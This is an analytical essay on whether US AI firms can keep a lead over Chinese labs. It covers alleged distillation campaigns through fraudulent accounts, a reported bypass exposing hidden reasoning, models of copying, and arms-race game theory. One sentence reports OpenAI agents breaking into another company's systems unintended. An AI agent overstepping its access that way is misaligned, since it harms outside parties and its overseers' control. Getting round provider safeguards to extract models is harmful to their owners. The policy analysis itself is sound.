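DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), to distill R1 into smaller models. The smallest kept most of R1's score on MATH but did little better on GPQA than the 25% expected from guessing. So distillation can pass on a narrow skill with little training, but broad knowledge needs a bigger model. Epoch AI calculates that matching the distilled models' scores without distillation would have taken orders of magnitude more pre-training compute for MATH and several times more for GPQA.

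DeepSeek was also distilling its own model, so it could see all of R1's reasoning. A company that distils Claude or GPT usually sees only the answers and whatever reasoning the owner chooses to show.

Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation makes training several times more efficient across a wider range of abilities. Ai2's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of the method, so it probably saved less than that. Distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than in practice. OpenAI's "mini" models, which it distils from its larger ones, are often worse at recalling facts. To reason well in many different settings, a follower's model still needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error.

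Epoch AI concludes that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but does not close it. This is more reassuring for someone who wants American companies to win than for someone worried about misuse, because a follower that never catches up can still release open models at each level of capability a few months after the leader reaches it.

In the same analysis, Epoch AI thought Chinese companies were unlikely to narrow the gap much in the next two to three years. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro have since trailed the frontier by less than the seven-month average for earlier Chinese models, so followers may gain more from the leaders than Epoch AI thought. But the gap could also be smaller because Moonshot had access to Nvidia chips abroad and American companies were holding back some of their best models.

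### What American companies and officials allege

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers that spread requests over thousands of accounts and replaced each one Anthropic banned. Anthropic says it identified the three companies from IP addresses, request metadata and, in Moonshot's case, matches with the public profiles of senior staff.

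A larger accusation followed in June. According to a letter to senators that Reuters saw, operators linked to Alibaba used almost 25,000 accounts to run 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5. Anthropic called it the largest known attack of its kind on the company, as reported in Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

To turn MiniMax's exchanges into an amount of training data, Epoch AI used a guess by Lambert that each contained about 10,000 tokens. Applying the same guess to all four companies gives a rough comparison with the 4 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to distil R1:

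| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens | Compared with the R1 distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | 0.4 times |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion | 8.5 times |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | 33 times |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288 billion | 72 times |

If Anthropic's counts are right, three of the four had plenty of material to improve a model. DeepSeek had much less, at least from Claude. But the amount of copying doesn't match the quality of the models. MiniMax allegedly took almost four times as much as Moonshot, yet it isn't among the eight developers in Lambert's July ranking. Alibaba allegedly took the most and came eighth, while Moonshot was third. This suggests that distillation doesn't explain the best Chinese developer's lead over the rest, though four companies are a small sample and they may have distilled other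 models too.

In MiniMax's case, at least, an advance at the frontier became training material for a follower almost immediately. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

In an April memo, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation. He also argued that the abilities of distilled models might not last as American companies got better at blocking the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

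In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable for K3. Researchers interviewed in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) objected that there was no evidence for the claim and pointed to the model's technical innovations. OpenAI's Greg Brockman thought it was too early to say whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, though he would have had an obvious reason to accuse a rival (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). Fable had also been on sale for only weeks when K3 came out, so distilling it could account for at most the last stages of K3's training.

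On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency published the most detailed official account of Chinese companies distilling American models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory lists which American models each company used. Z.ai, for example, allegedly extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. The advisory also says that the famous $5.6 million cost of training a DeepSeek model leaves out the data DeepSeek got through distillation. According to CyberScoop, it describes distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

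The advisory's account of the traffic supports the claim that distillation was widespread, but it doesn't establish that distillation was the core of any company's strategy. That depends on how good the models would have been without it. A company could take billions of tokens from Claude and still make most of its progress through its own work.

On September 30, OpenAI added its own case in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes an effort to extract its models' normally hidden reasoning. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that 4,000 users sent 16,000 suspicious prompts on July 24 and 25, and that there were 15,000 suspicious users by the time OpenAI stopped the campaign on July 28. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but published no technical evidence,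 citing security. Moonshot launched K3 before most of the activity, so the campaign can't explain K3's abilities, but it might have helped with K3.1 Pro.

### China's answer, and borrowing in the other direction

None of the six accused companies responded to requests for comment on the September advisory, and China's government has mostly answered for them. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), published on the day Moonshot was due to release K3's weights, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said that the accusations lacked evidence and ignored the very short interval between American and Chinese releases, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. In September the ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique, accused the US of a double standard and threatened countermeasures, according to *China dismisses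 US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

The ministry gave no evidence for its own accusation either. Its point about short intervals has some merit, since a company can't build a whole model from outputs that became available only weeks earlier. But a follower can add such outputs near the end of training, as MiniMax apparently planned to. Calling distillation normal doesn't address the complaint about fraudulent accounts.

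Chinese inventions have helped American developers. DeepSeek published both methods described above, and developers elsewhere have widely adopted GRPO. K3's own design has mixed origins. Interconnects traces its attention mechanism, the part that connects different pieces of a text, to Gated Delta Networks, which researchers introduced in late 2024, building on an earlier design called Mamba. Moonshot developed its own version, Ai2 used a similar one in an Olmo model, and Alibaba's Qwen adopted a related design. Much of this work came from universities, and it moved from publication to a frontier-scale model in under two years without developers needing to extract it from Claude.

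Prominent American developers were also building products directly on open Chinese models in the summer of 2026, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026). This is better evidence about the market than about who leads the research, because a company can build a product on a published model without using it to advance the frontier.

On this evidence, Chinese developers have both copied and invented a lot. People disagree about how much of their progress would continue if there were less to copy.

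### A worked example

Suppose the frontier is at 0 on some index of ability and gains 2 points a month, while open models are 6 months, or 12 points, behind. If the leaders then slow to 1 point a month, the frontier reaches 24 after two years instead of 48. Without the slowdown, open models would have reached 36 by then.

Developers who only copy reach each level 6 months after the leaders do. For the first 6 months of the slowdown, they still have the leaders' earlier, faster progress to copy. After that they advance at 1 point a month and stay 6 points behind. At month 24 they are at 18, half the 36 they would have reached without the slowdown. Developers who work independently are unaffected by the slowdown, so they pass the leaders at month 12 and still reach 36 by month 24.

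If open models' level is the average of these two paths, they pass the frontier at month 18 and stand at 27 after 24 months. More generally, let c be the share of progress that is copied. After month 6, the level of open models at month t is

(t − 6)(2 − c),

and they pass the frontier, which stands at t, in month

6(2 − c) / (1 − c).

The same method works if the leaders speed up to 3 points a month, which takes the frontier to 72 after two years.

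| Share copied | Month open models pass a slower frontier | Their level at month 24, slower frontier | Their level at month 24, faster frontier | Their lag behind the faster frontier at month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 36 | 36 | 12 months |
| Half | 18 | 27 | 45 | 9 months |
| Three quarters | 30 | 22.5 | 49.5 | 7.5 months |
| Nine tenths | 66 | 19.8 | 52.2 | 6.6 months |
| All | Never | 18 | 54 | 6 months |

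The effect of speeding up or slowing down therefore depends on how much of the followers' progress is copied. If followers only copy, the leaders keep the same lead whether they speed up or slow down, but speeding up raises the level that everyone can download from 36 to 54. If followers are independent, speeding up doubles the lead to 12 months without changing the open level, while slowing down soon loses the lead. So the belief that Chinese developers mostly copy is a poor reason to race them.

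The averaging is crude because it keeps the copied share fixed, while a real follower has less to copy as it gets closer. Suppose followers gain 1 point a month from their own work, and copying adds more the further behind they are. If copying adds another point a month when the gap is 12 points, the gap stays constant while the frontier gains 2 points a month, and half of the followers' progress is copied, as before. When the frontier slows to 1 point a month, the followers' own work keeps pace with it and copying gradually narrows the gap. After 24 months they are at roughly 22, about a point and a half behind, and they never pass the frontier.

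Whether open models would overtake the leaders depends on which of the two reasonable readings of "half copied" is used. Under both, open models would be well below the 36 they would otherwise have reached. Under the second, followers overtake only if their own work advances faster than the slowed frontier, so the size of the slowdown matters as much as the share copied. If the frontier halted completely, any developer making some independent progress would eventually pass it.

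### Could the United States slow everyone down by itself?

The newsletter essay *America First*, published around the beginning of August 2026, builds on a tension between two common claims. The first is that China will overtake the United States if American companies slow down. The second is that Chinese companies have kept up by borrowing from public American models. If the second claim is largely true, the first is doubtful, and the United States might be able to slow AI progress around the world without a treaty.

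The essay uses a rough estimate to suggest how much Kimi K3 owed to American models. Independent researcher Gavin Leech shared the estimate after K3's release, and the essay's author doesn't know how confident Leech would be in the numbers and calls the whole argument speculative. The essay also credits Chinese companies with several techniques that have become central to American models. The estimate is weak evidence, but people in this debate need to find out how much models like K3 owe to American ones.

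The American government took both positions in September 2026. Its agencies called copying the core of Chinese companies' strategy, and within a week Trump rejected a slowdown to keep America's lead over China. An official could hold both views by arguing that Chinese companies copy now but would switch to their own research if they had to. Nobody in the administration seems to have made that argument, though, and it would mean that copying is less essential than the agencies said. China's Ministry of Commerce has the opposite problem, because if Chinese progress is as independent as it says, American politicians are right to think that a one-sided slowdown would put China in front.

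Anthropic's position is more consistent but awkward for the company. It says that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, and it sells some of the most copied ones. If it is right, each public release of a better Claude probably raises the level of Chinese open models somewhat. Anthropic has asked for government action against distillation, which would reduce this effect without slowing the company down.

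Lambert makes the main opposing case in Interconnects. He thinks K3 owes little to distillation, and argued that Chinese companies are extremely good at building models in the same way as American ones. He expects open models to cross every important capability threshold eventually, regardless of the law. On this view, restrictions would only delay that and might falsely reassure people that they no longer had to prepare for it.

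Lambert knows the technical work well and has visited Moonshot, so his judgement of K3 deserves more weight than an official's unsupported accusation. But he was rejecting a narrower claim than the one in *America First*. A developer that never trained on Claude's output could still learn from Anthropic which abilities are possible and which products people will pay for. In the same article, Lambert suggested that Chinese companies are so efficient partly because catching up is cheaper than pushing the frontier in large steps. If so, they would have to do more of the expensive work themselves if the frontier slowed, and they would slow down too.

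Even if open models will eventually reach a dangerous level, the timing also matters a lot. If they reach it in 2029 instead of 2027, people have two more years to repair software or stockpile vaccines.

### Does withholding the best models break the link?

A company can also keep its best models private and go on improving them. *America First* raises this possibility, since slowing what the public can use doesn't necessarily slow progress inside the companies. The United States could then slow open models while keeping its lead, which seems to be just what the lead argument calls for.

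Withholding a model blocks the most useful form of copying, because nobody can distil a model they can't query. Epoch AI lists this among the reasons distillation may not let followers keep up. Limiting access to a few trusted customers also makes misuse much easier to watch for than it is among millions of anonymous ones. Closing individual accounts is a weak substitute, since Anthropic found one reseller network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

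Followers can still catch up in other ways when a company keeps a model private. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, every rival learned that such a model was possible. Researchers still change jobs, and spies can still steal weights. Followers can also distill the models that are on sale. According to Anthropic's June letter, this was a way for China to reach Mythos Preview's abilities sooner, although few people could use Mythos Preview itself. A company that uses a private model to improve its next public one also passes on some of the private model's abilities, but with a delay.

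Hiding a model's reasoning while selling its answers gives partial protection at best. OpenAI fixed the flaw behind the July campaign, but Johnson reports that, according to OpenAI, other companies' models had the same weakness. The September advisory recommended another defence, secretly giving worse answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers who were wrongly suspected would also get worse answers and have no way to know.

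Even a partial barrier to copying could help. In the second version of the worked example, halving the rate of copying while the frontier keeps gaining 2 points a month would gradually widen the gap from 12 points to 24, extending the lead from 6 months to 12. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Anthropic cares so much about distillation. The lead could be smaller if followers responded by doing more research of their own.

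Withholding models also has drawbacks for safety. It gives outsiders less chance to test them, and it concentrates the most powerful systems in a few companies whose internal precautions METR has already found inadequate. Withholding probably weakens the link between the frontier and open models, but a company that withholds a model while racing ahead internally has dealt only with the danger of misuse and could still lose control of the model.

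### What would settle the question?

*America First* proposes measuring how much of a new foreign model's ability comes from the public abilities of American ones. This is the right quantity to measure, but nobody can observe it directly, because it depends on how good a model like K3 would have been if Claude and GPT did not exist.

The steady lag of open models doesn't show how much they gain from advances at the frontier. The lag would stay constant if followers copied everything, but Epoch AI offers another explanation, that the gap in compute hasn't changed much. Independent developers would also stay roughly the same distance behind if their budgets grew as fast as the leaders'. Comparing models' favourite words and phrases can suggest that one model learned from another, but not how much it improved as a result.

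An open developer could measure the effect of distillation by training the same model twice with the same computing power, once with a stronger model's outputs and once without. Ai2 would be well placed to do this because it already publishes its training data. The experiment would not measure what open developers learn from the leading companies' papers, products and former employees.

The best evidence would come from watching what followers do after the frontier changes speed. Suppose researchers estimated

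follower's gain this month = a + b × (leader's gain L months earlier),

where L is the usual lag. If followers only copied, b would be close to 1 and a close to 0. If they were independent, b would be close to 0. The leader's gains would have to include unreleased models, at least confidentially, since otherwise a company that merely delayed a launch would seem to have slowed down. Researchers would also need to separate copying from causes that affect everyone at once, such as a better chip or a published method.

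The frontier has not yet slowed enough to show whether open models would slow with it. OpenAI's pauses in August 2026 were short, and other American companies kept going. Moonshot released the much-improved K3.1 Pro in October, after OpenAI had shut down the July campaign, which suggests that Moonshot didn't need continuous access through that route. But it might already have collected what it needed, or have used other accounts. The November limits on overseas chips came along with a crackdown on distillation, so if Chinese progress slows in 2027, it will be hard to tell which of the two was responsible.

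Researchers may be able to run a smaller test on one skill at a time. If American companies withheld one skill, such as writing working attacks on browsers, but kept selling the rest of the model, researchers could compare how soon Chinese models acquired the withheld skill and the skills on sale. Kimi K3 was weak at attacking browsers, but it was also weak at the hardest mathematics, which American companies do sell, so its weaknesses can't yet be explained simply by which skills were available to copy.

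## Does seeking a lead make the race with China worse?

Chinese developers can copy American advances in AI, and the Chinese government can also respond to what Americans say those advances are for. Some Americans have said the goal is lasting military superiority. Critics of the argument for a lead over China think that such statements, and the policies behind them, create the rivalry that the lead is supposed to protect against. Defenders reply that China will cooperate more readily once the United States is comfortably ahead.

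### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, one state builds up its strength to protect itself, and a rival that can't be sure the build-up is defensive builds up too. Both end up less safe, even if neither wanted to attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. AI meets the second condition in cybersecurity, because a model that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in another country's.

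*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that a rival's AI capabilities are also hard to measure, because satellites can photograph missile silos but not what a model can do. Two governments could therefore enter a crisis each believing it was ahead, or each afraid it was falling behind. A government that feared AI would find its missile submarines might fire early, even if the fear was unjustified. It might also let AI make nuclear decisions to save time, which would probably tempt the weaker side most. An AI race would also add to the existing dispute over Taiwan, because much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from there.

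It is harder to show that American policy has already had this effect. Graylin argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (Asia Society) that export controls have sped up China's drive to make its own chips. They probably have, but the drive began earlier. China set up a national chip fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency an industrial goal in 2015, seven years before the US restricted sales of AI chips.

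### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to get AGI first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the reasons for such a race are also reasons against it. They grant its supporters two assumptions: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival.

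The first danger is war. A decisive advantage over a nuclear power requires a way to stop it from retaliating, so an American project close to success would threaten the survival of China and Russia. They might risk a limited attack on data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman note that supporters of a lead have given both countries grounds for worry. Amodei, for example, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

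Better security doesn't remove this danger. If spies can steal the project's work, the rival keeps up and the lead disappears. If they can't, the rival has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the US to race without a serious risk of war:

- China doesn't realise what superintelligence would mean. But then China isn't racing for it, and the US has less reason to race.
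- The US hides how close it is. That would be hard, because such a project needs huge amounts of power, chips and staff.
- China thinks it has a good chance of winning. But then the race is close, and the US has no spare time for safety.

This last case is awkward for anyone who wants a long lead for safety, because the long lead is what would make China desperate.

The second danger is losing control of the AI. A state would get a decisive advantage only if AI improved so fast that nobody could catch up or step in, and that speed would leave little time to learn to control it. An uncontrolled system able to defeat China's army could also defeat America's. The third danger is concentrated power. Whoever controlled the system, perhaps a company or a few officials, would have as great an advantage over other Americans as over China, and could use it to stage a coup.

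The argument is strong against someone who accepts both assumptions, as Aschenbrenner does, but much weaker against someone who expects AI to spread gradually. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the more common American aim of staying ahead in technology generally, and say that the US can pursue that aim without such a race. But China would have to be able to tell the difference, and remarks about an "eternal 1991" make that harder.

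The risk of war may also be lower than the paper suggests. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. They also find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over research that seems harmless. But they add that the US risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that an attack would become more likely if one side's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself.

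### How much trust would restraint need?

Supporters of racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it expected the other to do the same. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the last two figures if one reads it in the usual order, but their definition requires this one.)

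The example doesn't say how much trust is enough, but one can work it out. Let R be a state's payoff when both hold back, T when it races alone, P when both race, and S when it holds back alone. If it thinks the other will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth pR + (1 − p)S and racing is worth pT + (1 − p)P. When R is greater than T and P is greater than S, it should hold back if

p ≥ (P − S) / (P − S + R − T).

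With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, each state needs to be only about 11% confident that the other won't race. But this threshold depends heavily on the low value they assign to racing alone. If that value were 9 instead of 2, the threshold would be 50%, and if it were above 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. The argument is therefore not going to persuade someone who thinks that superintelligence is fairly easy to control and that victory would be wonderful.

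Katzke and Futerman also show why a state might race despite the danger to everyone. Suppose the US sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the US doesn't. If Chinese dominance would be as bad for the US as losing control, the US builds it. It would stop if an agreement brought the chance of China building one below 10%.

Such an agreement needs verification. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the ordinary economy. That has become harder to believe because the American companies closest to superintelligence sell each new model for coding and customer service. Inspectors would have to decide which training run for an ordinary product had gone too far.

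### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks (head of the Center for AI Safety), Schmidt (former head of Google) and Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) expect that if one state makes an aggressive attempt to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project. The sabotage would start with secret cyberattacks and might later include strikes on data centres. They think this threat could keep the peace, and call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that the AI powers are already in this position, because sabotage is relatively easy. They also want states to compete economically and militarily, and to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

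If they are right, a very long lead wouldn't make it safe to slow down, because rivals would have the most reason to attack just when the leader seemed about to get out of their reach. The leader could reassure them by letting them see its work or by promising to stop at some point, but either would reduce the advantage it was trying to gain.

A difference in timing weakens the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack everyone can see, but under MAIM a state has to act before the harm, on uncertain evidence about what a rival's model might soon do. It could strike too late or attack a project that was never a bid for dominance. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a project, and strikes on another nuclear power's data centres could start the war the threat was meant to prevent. Deterrence might still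 work if each side merely feared sabotage, but that fear is untested, so it is a poor basis for deciding how large a lead is safe.

### Is China in the same race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, doubts that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. In his 2026 book chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he concludes that the story of a race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors probably believe the story, while others may be exaggerating the threat. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have used the argument since 2023 to ask for favourable policies.

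China's published plans give him some support. The government's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mostly about use. It sets targets for AI agents and devices of more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but no target date for superintelligence. Qianlong's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary on a state-run Beijing site, likewise describes AI as a driver of industry and productivity. The risks it lists are false information, privacy leaks, biased algorithms and malicious use. However, the government's 2017 AI plan did aim to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, so China has had its own ambition to lead.

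The heads of some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate goal. They sound much like American AI executives, which fits Lambert's impression that Chinese developers want the same things. But neither was talking about military dominance, and a company pursuing superintelligence is not the same as a state project to build it.

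Graylin, who has spent 35 years building technology businesses in China, argues that American companies are chasing superintelligence while Chinese companies are putting "good enough" AI into factories, hospitals and phones. He thinks nobody can win the race for good, because competitors will copy any advance, and points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Chinese companies mostly compete with one another for customers. After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell them H200 chips, the Chinese government made them get approval to buy the chips, which would be strange if it wanted superintelligence as fast as possible.

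The chip approvals are good evidence against a crash programme in 2026, though they also fit a longer race in which China wants to stop depending on American suppliers. Graylin's game theory is less convincing. He compares AI to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, and argues that the US is foolishly hunting alone. But American companies don't need China's help to build superintelligence, though they might need it to make the result safe. He also accepts that the security side of the competition is closer to a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

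Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded nuclear weapons. Chinese companies publish many of their best models, and the US has repeatedly loosened its chip controls. However, a lack of public signs is only weak evidence that there is no secret military work. Chinese aims could also change within months, since the companies already have the researchers. Even a Chinese company that isn't racing and only wants to sell cheap models could publish one that helps someone make a pathogen.

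Most likely, then, Chinese companies want AGI, while the government mainly wants AI throughout the economy and independence from American technology. Aschenbrenner's account of both countries racing to superintelligence therefore describes 2026 poorly. But the US could still start such a race by convincing Beijing that whoever gets there second loses for good.

### How Chinese state media read the slowdown

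The reaction to Amodei's September essay shows how a safety proposal can look from China. The state-run Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) described the proposal as an attempt to preserve market dominance. One Beijing analyst told the paper that the leading companies wanted to turn a short-term technical lead into permanent barriers. The article pointed out that Anthropic had just disclosed plans for a huge share sale and was still buying vast amounts of computing power. It also quoted David Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture.

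State media don't show what officials think in private, and the newspaper had an obvious interest in discrediting an American company. But its criticism largely had a basis in Amodei's essay, which combined a slowdown with tighter chip controls, action against distillation and a call for democracies to keep their lead. Amodei also wanted China to accept similar limits on its pace, so a Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that he was asking China to stop while it was behind. When a reporter asked about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper the governance of AI.

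Chip controls may still be worthwhile, but Beijing can more easily reject a proposal for shared restraint when it comes with measures to hold China back, even if its author is sincere about safety.

### Would a comfortable lead make China readier to deal?

Noah Smith argues the opposite in Noahpinion. He thinks both countries have good reasons to guard against catastrophes and perhaps to regulate the pace of AI. But he also thinks that because the Chinese Communist Party seeks power, China is much more likely to cooperate if the US is comfortably ahead. He therefore wants the US to keep its lead even if the goal is cooperation. Anthropic argues in *2028* that safety talks are most likely to succeed when the US lead is large.

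This argument is sensible for the follower, since a state that expects to lose a race gives up little by calling it off. The leader may also be able to take more risks to reach an agreement, because it would have time to respond if the other side cheated. But a lead gives it less reason to want an agreement. The table applies the formula above to some possible positions. Only the first row uses Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, and the others use invented ones to show what a lead could change.

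| Position | Both hold back (R) | Races alone (T) | Both race (P) | Holds back alone (S) | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two level rivals | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |
| Follower, far behind | 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 6% |
| Follower, if the deal keeps it behind | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 33% |
| Leader, if its lead doesn't protect it from cheating | 10 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 56% |
| Leader, if its lead does protect it | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 20% |

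Smith's argument corresponds to the second row, where the follower needs less trust than a rival in an even race because it expects to lose the race. The third row is the position the Global Times complained of, where a deal freezes the gap. Such a deal is worth less to the follower, which then has more reason to keep racing. In both of its rows, the leader needs more trust than a rival in an even race, because it expects to do fairly well from racing. With other numbers, a lead could make both sides more willing to make a deal, but this isn't guaranteed.

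Smith also points out that AI hacking has no equivalent of mutually assured destruction, so a country far ahead could attack another's banks without fear of a similar reply. He imagines China doing this to America, but China would find an American lead just as frightening. A lead big enough to make China negotiate may also make it consider sabotage.

Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's version of the plan also assumes the US would use its advantage to build a safety regime. A government that had won the race might decide it no longer needed one.

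### Arms control when one side was ahead

Earlier arms talks don't show a simple link between a lead and an agreement:

| Talks | Who was ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | The US could outbuild Japan | Japan accepted a smaller fleet, then left the treaty in 1936 |
| Baruch Plan for atomic energy, 1946 | The US alone had the bomb | No agreement; the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 |
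| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | The US had several times as many warheads | A ban on all tests except underground ones |
| SALT I, 1972 | Neither side by much | Limits on missiles and missile defences |

The naval treaty is the strongest example in Smith's favor. Japan accepted three tons of large warships for every five that the US and Britain could each have, largely because it couldn't win a building race. But the inequality became a grievance in Japan, and the country left the treaty when its government no longer wanted the limits.

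The Baruch Plan is the closest parallel to Aschenbrenner's proposal, because it was also an offer from a country with a monopoly on a decisive weapon. The US would have given up its bombs only after international inspection and control were in place, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first. Moscow had good reason to think it could soon build its own bomb, and preferred to do so. A leader's offer is less attractive to a follower that expects to catch up, as China would if it were only months behind.

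These four cases are a small selection, and the treaties had other causes, including the Cuban missile crisis before the test ban. But how easily countries could check compliance seems to have mattered at least as much as the balance of power. They could count each other's battleships, detect nuclear tests in the atmosphere from far away, and watch missile silos by satellite. The Baruch Plan, by contrast, needed inspectors inside the Soviet Union. An AI agreement would probably need inspectors inside data centres, so even if a lead persuaded China to negotiate, the hardest part would still be agreeing on inspections.

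### The talks of 2026

The two governments first held official talks about AI in 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the US brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* also suggests that China treated the talks partly as a way to stabilise relations. Unofficial meetings have been more technical. At one in Dubai in November 2025, experts from both countries worked through scenarios and discussed what each side meant by "loss of control", according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025).

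Official talks resumed after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Brookings (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and that China confirmed a dialogue between the governments. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* pointed out that Beijing had announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington had not yet issued a matching statement.

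Xi made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, less than two weeks after Amodei's essay. He said the two countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Afterwards, both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange planned for November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements, except that the American one uses Trump's new name for AI, "super intelligence".

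The incident channel addresses part of the security dilemma, though it doesn't limit what either country can build. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without anyone at OpenAI intending it. If American agents did the same to a Chinese bank, Beijing might take it for an attack. A quick explanation could prevent retaliation if Beijing believed it.

Trump said he and Xi hadn't spent much time on AI. On September 26 he rejected closer cooperation, saying America was leading China by a lot and "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (ChinaTechNews, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Three days later a Chinese spokesperson said Beijing was willing to keep up exchanges through the inter-governmental dialogue (Beijing Review, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Trump again turned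 down joint safety work in early October (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

China again called for talks in October, when Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two countries should discuss AI rules that could apply worldwide, according to state news agency Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). When the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Xi repeated that AI should stay under human control, and Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

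Trump's refusal is direct evidence against part of the claim that a lead helps cooperation. China was willing to talk, and Trump gave the US lead as his reason for not going further. He also thinks the dangers are a hoax, so another president might use the same lead differently. But a strategy that depends on the president wanting a deal has to work with the presidents the US actually elects.

The evidence about China is weaker. General calls for human control require no concessions from Beijing, and it has not publicly offered to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. It also benefits from looking reasonable while Washington refuses. Smith and Anthropic could add that the American lead in 2026 was only months, so nobody has yet tried negotiating with a comfortable lead. Graylin believes that the gap was once 12 to 14 months and had shrunk to two or three by the spring of 2026. If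 so, official talks went further after the lead had shrunk than they had in 2024. But this compares only two moments, and much else had changed between them, including China's growing interest in AI safety.

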